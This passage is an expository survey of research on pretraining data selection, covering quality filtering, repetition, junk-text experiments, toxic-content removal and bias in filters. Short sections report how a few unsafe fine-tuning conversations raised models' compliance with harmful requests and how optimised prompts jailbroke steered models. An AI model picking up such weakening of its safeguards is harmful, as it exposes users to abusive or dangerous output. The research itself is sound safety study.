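A tier's starting value describes how quickly a model's error falls as it trains on fresh examples from that tier, and τ is the number of repeats it takes to halve this value. The best tenth of the data had a starting value of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, another pass over the best tenth helped less than a first pass over the fourth-best.

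The best threshold therefore depends on how long the model will train. For accuracy on ImageNet, the photograph-recognition test, the fitted curves gave these answers:

| Training examples | Best share of the pool to keep |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Top 10% |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% |
| More than 350 million | Top 30% |

The exact crossover points don't apply to language models. Training on image-caption pairs compares each pair with many others, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that with a pool ten times larger, unfiltered data might need many more passes to catch up with filtered data.

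### Repeating better documents

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on text, using DCLM-Baseline and a reproduction of RefinedWeb that contains all of DCLM-Baseline and is about ten times larger. A developer with enough compute for one pass over the larger corpus could instead make ten passes over the smaller one.

Ten passes over the better text gave the best results at several compute budgets, but only with stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation. The table gives scores on 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters. Each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, counting repeats, so more passes meant fewer distinct documents.

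| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

With the usual weight decay, models trained for ten passes scored 6.1 points lower than models trained for a single pass over fresh text. Doubling the weight decay reduced the gap to 2.7 points. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes.

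A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. In one test, Fang and colleagues filled a training budget of 138 billion tokens from a pool of 280 billion, many of them duplicates. They removed the duplicates and included between zero and five copies of each document, with more copies of higher-quality documents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mix scored 41.2. Repeating the best documents equally gave 40.4, and leaving the duplicates as they were gave 34.1. When they could choose from the full 3.8 trillion tokens, a single copy of each of the best documents worked best.

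These results favour strict pruning at the budgets tested, but Fang and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear when text is much scarcer than compute. A few passes over RefinedWeb would then probably be better than many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

### The best loss a dataset allows

Mohri and colleagues tested this extreme case. Their measure of a dataset's worth leaves out the cost of compute:

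L*(D) = the minimum, over M and N, of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

Here A is the training method, which takes a dataset D, a number of parameters M and a number of training steps N, and produces a model. The function ℓ gives that model's loss on test text. L*(D) is therefore the lowest loss reachable by training a model of any size on D for any number of steps. To estimate it, the researchers increased both M and N until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute.

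Researchers drew random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens from raw Common Crawl text and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The lightest filter, the common-word rule alone, kept about half the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline, kept 2.1 percent.

The reported loss is an average over three collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic educational texts. All three are much cleaner than raw Common Crawl, so if anything the test favoured the filtered versions.

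The 15-million-parameter model never did as well on raw text as on text from the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes over the data. With 330 million parameters or more, raw text eventually beat all five filtered versions, and larger models needed less training to reach that point. As compute increased, raw text went from the worst choice to the best. Scores on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern but were noisier.

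The strictest filter left only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens (2.1 percent), so it may have done worse simply because it provided too little data. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, slightly more than the RefinedWeb version contained. Raw text and the looser filters still gave better results.

Different training settings might have helped the filtered versions more. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for their 200 million tokens was between 0.8 and 3.2, while Mohri and colleagues tried nothing above 0.5. The difference is smaller than it looks because Mohri and colleagues used higher learning rates, which make a given weight decay act more strongly. But all the filtered versions except the two loosest had fewer than 200 million tokens, and overfitting is worst on small datasets. Better settings could raise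 the amount of compute needed before raw text does better than filtered text.

### Adding junk on purpose

If large models can use text that filters reject, they may also tolerate junk. Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of it to the 670-million-token sample.

For one kind of added text, the researchers made up 10,000 words of three to eight random letters each and strung them together in random order, so the documents carried no information about language. For the other, they took new pages from Common Crawl and shuffled the words within each page. At most, they added eight times as much shuffled text as raw text, which left only about a tenth of the mixture intact.

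The smallest model did worse with any amount of shuffled text. At 330 million parameters, the mixtures with shuffled text overtook the plain sample after about 11 billion training tokens, except the one with the most junk, which was still improving when training ended. Random strings slowed the models down, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

Large models can benefit from shuffled pages because they can still learn which words occur together. A shuffled guide to truing a bicycle wheel still contains "spoke", "rim" and "tension", though the instructions are lost. The shuffled pages were also extra data that the plain sample lacked, so the experiment shows that a badly damaged page can be better than no page, but not that damage is harmless.

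The shuffled text did cause one lasting problem. A model trained with twice as much shuffled text as raw text was better at predicting ordinary documents overall, but worse at predicting their first word. The model can't tell whether a document's words are in order until it has seen a few of them, so at the start it has to allow for both possibilities.

### Where raw text overtakes filtered text

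The amount of training that raw text needs to beat filtered text depends on the size of the pool. For a given model size, Mohri and colleagues defined the crossing point as the least training on the raw pool that beats the best result a model can reach on the RefinedWeb version of the same pool with any amount of training.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the usual formula gives the compute at each crossing point:

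| Raw pool | Passes needed | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.67 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

For the smallest pool, the compute needed is 6 × 10⁹ × 0.67 × 10⁹, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. For the largest, it is 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹, or 6 × 10²⁰. A pool 15 times larger therefore needs about 150 times as much compute before raw text gives better results than pruned text.

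A larger pool delays the crossing because more data remains after filtering. RefinedWeb keeps about 87 million tokens of the smallest pool, which a billion-parameter model soon exhausts, but about 1.3 billion tokens of the largest, enough for much more training.

Larger models need far fewer passes over the data to reach a crossing point, while small ones may never reach one. A model with 80 million parameters reached one on the smallest pool but not on the 10-billion-token pool. Extra training can't always make up for a model's small size, because loss starts to rise after too many passes. The latest crossing point observed came after about 122 passes.

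### The projection to the whole web

The full pool of raw text has 240 trillion tokens, far too many for an experiment like this, so Mohri and colleagues estimated its crossing point by extending the trend from their small pools.

They tried two rules for how model size and training length would grow together. Under one, a model trains on 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio they take from DeepSeek V4. Under the other, it makes four passes over the pool. For each model size, each rule gives one pool size at which raw text just catches up, and the compute needed to reach that point. Plotted on logarithmic scales, these points lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to 240 trillion tokens gives about 10³⁰ FLOP under both rules.

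That agreement offers limited reassurance because the rules imply very different training runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 10,000 trillion tokens, or 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The largest pool in the experiments was also 24,000 times smaller than the full one, and the projected run would use over a billion times as much compute as the ten-pass run in the table, so a slight bend in the line could change the estimate substantially.

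The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The projected crossing point is 2,000 times higher. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase takes between four and five years. Mohri and colleagues cite a slightly slower forecast, with runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

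Even then, the projection would show only that raw text works better than RefinedWeb, the only filter tested in this part of the study. A looser filter that removes only random strings and exact copies might still be better than none. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important below the crossing point.

### Why junk need not interfere

Mohri and colleagues explain their results with a simple model, a single matrix that turns inputs into predictions. The rank of the matrix limits how many independent patterns it can represent. The training data comes from several tasks whose inputs never overlap, so the task can be identified from the input alone.

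Suppose three tasks each need one pattern: predicting spam (strength 3), physics (strength 2), and wheel repair (strength 1). A task's strength reflects how common it is and how much there is to predict. A rank-3 matrix can represent all three tasks, so its only error is random noise. With rank 2, one task must be left out, which adds an error equal to the square of that task's strength. The best rank-2 matrix therefore keeps spam and physics and drops wheel repair.

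Pruning the spam would let the small matrix learn both useful tasks. The large matrix would gain nothing, because it could already represent the spam without disturbing the rest. This matches the experiments, in which small models needed filtering and large ones didn't. But a real language model is far more complicated than one matrix. The proof also assumes unlimited training examples, so it doesn't show how much text or compute a model would need.

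The proof also assumes that the model can tell good inputs from bad ones. It can't do this from the first word of a shuffled document, or when a false claim appears in an ordinary-looking article. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough text naming the wrong capital of France would teach a model the wrong capital.

For such cases, they derive a condition under which pruning helps even a large model. The filter has to keep a larger share of the correct examples than of the incorrect ones. Suppose 100 passages answer a question about wheels, and 90 are correct. A filter that keeps 45 correct passages and one incorrect passage raises the share of correct answers from 90 to 98 percent. A stricter filter that keeps nine correct passages and two incorrect ones lowers it to 82 percent. The condition applies to the text close to the question, so a filter can improve the corpus as a whole and still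 make the model worse on a particular subject.

Developers can also make poor text easier to recognise by labelling it. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents for qualities such as accuracy and educational value. Before training, they put a label, from "low" to "high", in front of each document. After training, a prompt can start with the label for the desired quality.

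A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with these labels on some of its mathematics and code averaged 48.7 percent across eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 percent for a model trained on the same documents without labels. In separate runs that continued training an existing model on mathematics or code, labels reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of up to 2.8, counting the compute used to produce the ratings.

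### What the small pools leave out

Random samples of a few billion tokens contain few duplicates, unlike the whole web. Fang and colleagues found that 33 percent of documents were near-duplicates in a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of the crawl, and 83 percent in a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. A full pool of 240 trillion tokens therefore has much less distinct text than its size suggests, and each pass over it already includes many repeats. Mohri and colleagues doubt that these duplicates would change their general conclusion, but they didn't test this.

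The raw text also dates from before 2023, when AI-generated pages were still rare. More recent crawls contain more of them, and their effect on the comparison is unknown. Developers now also add their own synthetic text. If raw pages help because they contain extra information, good synthetic text would only delay the point at which they outperform pruned ones. If raw pages help mainly by making memorisation harder, synthetic text might do that better, and raw pages might never outperform pruned ones.

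All the models were dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models may be less stable and may need more carefully chosen data. The data mix stayed the same throughout training, and none of the models were turned into assistants.

### The "brain rot" experiments

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, did test finished assistants, and their results seem to point the other way. They further trained four downloadable models, which had already been post-trained, on posts from Twitter, now X. They then gave each model a short round of instruction training and tested its reasoning, its handling of long texts and its response to harmful requests.

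The study defined junk in two ways. The first, based on engagement, counted a post as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the second, a language model sorted posts by content and marked clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims as junk. Each set had only 1.22 million tokens, and training made three passes over it.

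Engagement-based junk did more damage. The table gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, including two further comparisons that the team ran with random posts and with ordinary web pages from C4:

| Further training on | School science, with written reasoning | Long-text tasks | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
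| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Short, popular tweets clearly did the most damage on all three measures. But C4 pages also lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, about half as much as those tweets did, so much of the decline on that test may come from any further training of this kind. On long texts, the damage was more specific to tweets, since C4 lowered the score by only 3.6 points and random tweets lowered it by 17.5.

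The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 86.4 percent on the reasoning test after training on the junk and 90.3 percent after training on the control posts. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, lost about 5 points on a version of the science test without written reasoning, although the team compared it only with the original model. The effect also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the gap on long texts between models trained on junk and those trained on control posts from 18.7 points to 4.3.

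In most of its wrong answers on the reasoning test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave no reasoning. The posts may have taught it to reply briefly without removing much of what it knew. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because when the team selected posts by popularity alone, reasoning scores were 16.6 points lower with popular posts than with unpopular ones, while selecting by length alone produced a gap of 10.0 points. Popular posts were also angrier and more negative, but the experiments don't show which property lowered the scores.

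The damage was also hard to undo. Even after training on ten times as many instruction examples as before, the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the reasoning test. Results from a personality questionnaire are harder to interpret, because the model's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after the junk but also rose to 39.7 after the control posts.

### Do the two results conflict?

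Mohri and colleagues added poor text to good text and allowed as much training as the larger dataset could support. Xing and colleagues instead kept the number of tokens fixed, so each junk post replaced a better one. Both lines of research support pruning when the training budget is fixed.

The experiments also differed in when the models saw junk and what it was mixed with. The filtering experiments included it in a broad mixture from the start of training, while the brain rot experiments took models that were already assistants and trained them further on junk alone. Xing and colleagues say they weren't simulating pretraining from scratch.

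The study's experiments with mixed data suggest that diluting junk posts reduces their harm. When junk, defined as short, popular posts, supplied 20 percent of the tokens and control posts supplied the rest, Llama scored 71.2 on reasoning and 89.7 on long texts, compared with 72.1 and 89.7 with no junk. At 50 percent junk, the long-text score fell to 80. When junk was defined by content instead, replacing a fifth of it with good posts removed the effect on reasoning.

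The order of the text probably matters less when the difference in quality is small. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models mostly on RefinedWeb, with DCLM-Baseline making up 10 or 20 percent of the tokens. Saving the better text for the end made almost no difference compared with mixing it in throughout. Switching suddenly from a broad mixture to only tweets is a much bigger change.

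The results are therefore compatible, but the filtering experiments don't rule out a brain rot effect in pretraining. A model could predict clean prose very well and still be more likely to skip its reasoning after post-training, and measuring loss wouldn't detect that. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain some large models on raw text and others on filtered text, give them all the same post-training, and compare their reasoning and their responses to harmful requests.

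The case for pruning is stronger in later training on small datasets. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), a theoretical paper, derives conditions under which a small selected set beats the full one, even when the selection is imperfect. These conditions depend on the amount and quality of the data. A developer who regularly updates a finished model with new social media posts has little data, much of it poor, and no large mixture to dilute it. Even randomly chosen posts made Llama worse in that setting, so the developer has good reason to prune heavily or mix the posts with better text.

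## What happens when hateful and toxic material is removed?

Removing hateful and toxic text is meant to change how a model behaves. Researchers usually test whether it does by giving the model provocative prompts and scoring its responses with an automatic classifier.

### How much harmful text web corpora contain

Many filters can't distinguish a page that promotes harm from one that discusses it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses three labels instead of two: toxic for pages that promote harm, topical for pages that report on, explain or try to prevent it, and safe for all others. A clinic's advice on recovering from an eating disorder is topical, while a post that encourages starvation is toxic.

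They covered five kinds of harm, so their "toxic" includes pornography, scams and health disinformation as well as abuse. The language model GPT-4o then labelled a million pages each from raw Common Crawl and from two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb:

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
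| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: ideological (disinformation, bias) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The filtered corpora have much less pornography than the raw crawl, but a slightly larger share of hate. Hate probably takes up a larger share because quality filters discard many shopping pages, which leaves proportionally more news, health and politics. Hateful pages make up 0.3 percent of FineWeb, so if they are of average length, they contain about 45 billion of its 15 trillion tokens.

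The figures for hate are rough. Among 491 pages that two experts also labelled, GPT-4o found 79 percent of the toxic pages but only 61 percent of the hateful ones. It often made mistakes on pages that merely report a hateful statement or a violent incident.

Mendu and colleagues also had six base models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, continue the openings of 10,376 web passages. The result was toxic about 10 percent of the time when the opening was safe, 12 percent when it was topical and 76 percent when it was toxic. The last figure overstates how much toxicity the models added, because GPT-4o judged the opening and the continuation together.

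### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

In the experiments described earlier, Longpre and colleagues removed toxic documents from C4 before training. They used the Perspective API, a service trained on online comments that scores text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). The table shows how question-answering scores changed as they lowered the threshold for removal:

| Documents removed | Share of C4 left | Change in question answering |
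|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues' strictest threshold, 0.3, removed 39 percent of the documents, but Mendu and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of C4 pages were toxic. Mendu and colleagues used a version of C4 from which Google had already removed pages with banned words, while Longpre and colleagues left those pages in, but that can't explain most of the difference. A threshold of 0.3 must remove a lot of harmless text.

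Having less text to train on doesn't fully explain the lower scores either. Filtering C4 for quality instead left only 46 percent of the text, but question answering still improved by 0.7 percent.

The models trained on filtered corpora produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. To measure recognition, Longpre and colleagues trained each model further on statements that people had labelled as offensive or harmless, then tested it on new ones. Models from the most heavily filtered corpora did worst. On every dataset, the best model was the one trained on the corpus from which the *least* toxic documents had been removed. This matters to platforms that use language models to moderate posts.

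The abilities to generate and to recognize toxic text seem to come from the same sources. Removing the books, which make up about 7 percent of the Pile, lowered toxic output by 6.2 percent and recognition by 1.3 percent. Removing a collection of web pages linked from Reddit had a similar effect. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2 percent, presumably because the remaining text was less polite on average.

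### Pretraining on 4chan

Longpre and colleagues didn't test what happens when a developer later trains or adjusts the model to be less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that this later step changes the effect of removing toxic material. Earlier research had found that such training suppresses a model's toxic behaviour without removing the underlying ability. They reasoned that if the ability remains anyway, it might help for the model to represent toxicity clearly enough that a developer can suppress it precisely.

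Their argument rests on how neural networks store concepts. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so that the activations shift that way when the concept is present. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

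E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

Here v(i) is a vector of length one in the direction of concept *i*. Entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction doesn't overlap with any other concept's, and 1 if it overlaps completely with another's. If the directions for toxicity and medicine overlapped by 0.8, pushing the model one step away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 of a step away from medicine.

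In a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. Adding examples of the rare patterns reduced their entanglement. Heavy filtering of a corpus might make toxicity one of these rare patterns.

To test this on real text, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, so that these made up 5 to 25 percent of the corpus. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so a loss of clean text couldn't explain any harm.

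They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic statements from the activations of single attention heads, the parts of the model that pass information between tokens. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, which matters more for the next step.

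That next step was steering, in which software shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues also tried DPO, a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on data that was 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that researchers use to test for toxic output.

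| Model and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
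| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Even an instruction to be respectful lowered the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 24.8, while the same instruction hardly changed the clean model's score.

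Strong steering also damages the model, raising its perplexity from 14 to about 25 (a loss of 3.23). A fair comparison therefore needs versions with similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model does much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Steering may have worked best on ToxiGen because the probes were trained on ToxiGen statements.

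The DPO result is more useful to developers because many already use this kind of training and it added little to the loss. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the benefit was much smaller, one or two points on each test.

With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10 percent 4chan data. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the best share was between 10 and 15 percent. General ability hardly changed. With equal numbers of training tokens, the MMLU score rose from 31.2 percent with no 4chan data to 32.8 percent at a 20 percent share, then fell to 31.4 percent at 25 percent.

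Li and colleagues also used software to optimise 200 prompts to make the models comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model. That is a difference of 15 prompts, which could be due to chance.

These results are a weak argument for leaving a normal web corpus unfiltered. A 10 percent share of 4chan is over 30 times the share of hateful pages that Mendu and colleagues found in C4 and FineWeb. The experiment shows how a large amount of abuse affects a small model, but gives little evidence on whether removing the last 0.3 percent helps. Steering also protects users only while it is on. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can run it without steering and get more abuse than from the clean model.

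### Unsafe examples in fine-tuning

Even a few harmful examples late in training can make a model less safe. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three downloadable models on 10,000 harmless conversations. They then repeated the training with 66 to 97 unsafe conversations added, less than 1 percent of the total. In one of the unsafe conversations, the user asks how to convince people that the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the reply outlines a disinformation campaign.

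The researchers put harmful requests from three collections to each model and had GPT-4o rate the answers. The table shows how often the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fully complied:

| Source of the unsafe examples and requests | Harmless training only | With unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 32.0% | 40.7% |
| XSTest-response | 62.0% | 86.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 56.0% | 60.0% |

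The rate also rose on all three collections for the two smaller models, which had about 1 billion parameters. It was already high after harmless training, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations hadn't taught the models to refuse.

This is consistent with the 4chan experiment. During pretraining, an abusive post is one of many kinds of text the model learns to predict, and the developer can still suppress the behaviour afterwards. The unsafe conversations came at the end of training, and the model learned from them how an assistant should answer. A developer could therefore keep some toxic text in the pretraining data but remove every unsafe example from the fine-tuning data.

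### Unsafe images

Image generators provide a more controlled test of pruning. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on several versions of a corpus of about 8 million captioned images. A classifier had marked 96,000, or 1.2 percent, as unsafe for showing nudity, violence, weapons, hate or similar content. The researchers removed these images for one version and duplicated them for others, then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 meant to provoke unsafe pictures.

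| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output, harmless prompts | Unsafe output, provocative prompts | Unsafe output, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

Users with harmless prompts would notice no difference between these models. With provocative prompts, unsafe output rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Removing the unsafe images had no measurable effect on picture quality or on how well the pictures matched their prompts.

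The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of 1 million images and a corpus of 8 million. Training on the smaller corpus, where unsafe images made up 9.6 percent of the total, led to 26.2 percent of the output being unsafe, compared with 20.6 percent for the larger corpus. A developer who can't find every unsafe image could therefore reduce the effect by adding safe ones.

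Even without unsafe training images, the model produced unsafe pictures for 16.6 percent of the prompts. To check whether the classifier had missed some unsafe images, the team removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, but this lowered the rate only to 13.6 percent. Most of the training images were AI-generated, but training on real photographs in their place raised the rate to 23.1 percent.

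This probably happens because the model combines things it has learned from harmless pictures. It could learn separately what knives, people and red liquid look like, then put them together when prompted for a stabbing. Friedrich and colleagues also replaced the text encoder, the separately trained component that converts the prompt into numbers, with one designed to suppress unsafe meanings. The rate then fell to 9.6 percent.

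Later training reversed much of the benefit of pruning. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive real images, which all four classifiers had marked as safe. In the model that had never trained on unsafe images, the rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. It rose by less in the others, so the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. They suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of all kinds, including unsafe ones.

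### Why text and images seem to differ

Pruning seems to weaken language models but not image models. Much of this difference comes from how much the researchers removed. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2 percent of their images. When Longpre and colleagues removed a similar share of text, about 2 percent, question answering didn't get worse either. The clear losses came when they removed between 14 and 39 percent of the text.

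The tests for language models and image generators also measure different abilities. A language model may have to recognise abuse as well as avoid writing it, and recognition is one of the abilities that filtering weakened. An image generator only produces pictures, so nobody tested whether the pruned model could still recognise an unsafe one. It also relies on its text encoder for much of the interpretation of the prompt, and pruning the images doesn't change that encoder.

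Some kinds of harmful output depend more on specific training examples than others. In the image experiments, sexual content and nudity in the output closely followed the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship. A model that has never trained on nude images has difficulty drawing them, but a humiliating scene can consist entirely of ordinary people and objects, with the context making it hateful. A hateful sentence can also consist entirely of ordinary words, so much of what text filters target resembles the harms that pruning images hardly affected.

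The main claim of the 4chan study has not been tested on image models. Without steering or post-training to reduce toxicity, text and image models both became more harmful as the share of harmful data increased. Harmful data seemed to benefit text models only after one of these treatments. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image models for appearance, which isn't an equivalent test.

### Whose writing the filters remove

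A filter for abusive text can also remove text by or about the targets of abuse. The best-known example is the blocklist Google used for C4, which was originally written to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Google removed a whole page if it contained a single listed word.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31 percent were in largely sexual groups, while others dealt with medicine, law, religion or infant care. The blocklist also removed legislative discussions of same-sex marriage, probably because it includes the word "sex".

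The team also estimated which variety of English each document used:

| Variety of English | Documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07 percent of C4 documents were in African American English. One reason is that a word can be a slur from one speaker and friendly from another, and a blocklist can't distinguish the two uses. The percentage is approximate because the software that identified the dialect was trained on tweets and census data, and web pages are written differently.

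*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) examined whether newer filters have similar effects. It surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training corpora and found that developers now disclose less about how they filter harmful text. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, didn't mention any such filter.

They then tested seven filters on samples from a 2024 Common Crawl release. In each sample, they matched about 128,000 mentions of named people with an online database that records gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed:

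| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
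| Quality classifier (Reddit links) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters target harmful text, and all of them removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. They didn't consistently remove a larger share of the mentions of people of post-colonial origin than of Westerners. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters make women, who are already underrepresented, even less visible.

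The overall effect on the corpus is small, however. Women made up about 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering and 21.2 percent after the blocklist, which had the largest effect of the five. Part of the loss comes from removing pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The two quality classifiers raised women's share, and the one based on Reddit links brought it to nearly 25 percent.

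These results don't contradict what Dodge and colleagues found about dialects, because counting famous names doesn't show whose writing a filter removes. A newer filter might remove few mentions of well-known women and still discard many pages in African American English.

The filters also often flagged different sentences as harmful. The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that fastText flagged. The quality classifiers removed few of the harmful sentences. The Wikipedia-based one kept 85 percent of all sentences and over 90 percent of the harmful ones, which may help explain why quality filtering made Longpre and colleagues' models more toxic.

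### Classifiers that consider context

Dodge and colleagues recommend abandoning blocklists, and BluBridge later abandoned them in its FLUX pipeline. But without a blocklist, a developer who wants to remove hateful pages needs a filter that can distinguish abuse from a report about abuse.

Mendu and colleagues built one called HarmFormer. It is a small model that considers up to 1,024 tokens of a page at once and labels the page as safe, topical or toxic for each of the five kinds of harm. It learned from 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled. The table shows how well it identified toxic pages in a test set:

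| Kind of harm | Flagged pages that were toxic | Toxic pages it found |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 92% | 88% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Illegal activity | 77% | 75% |
| Ideological | 64% | 57% |
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |
| All toxic pages | 88% | 81% |

The HarmFormer classifier detects pornography and self-harm well, but it misses more than half of the hateful pages. About 40 percent of the pages it flags as hateful aren't, and many of its errors involve pages that only report on hate or violence, which it was meant to distinguish from harmful pages.

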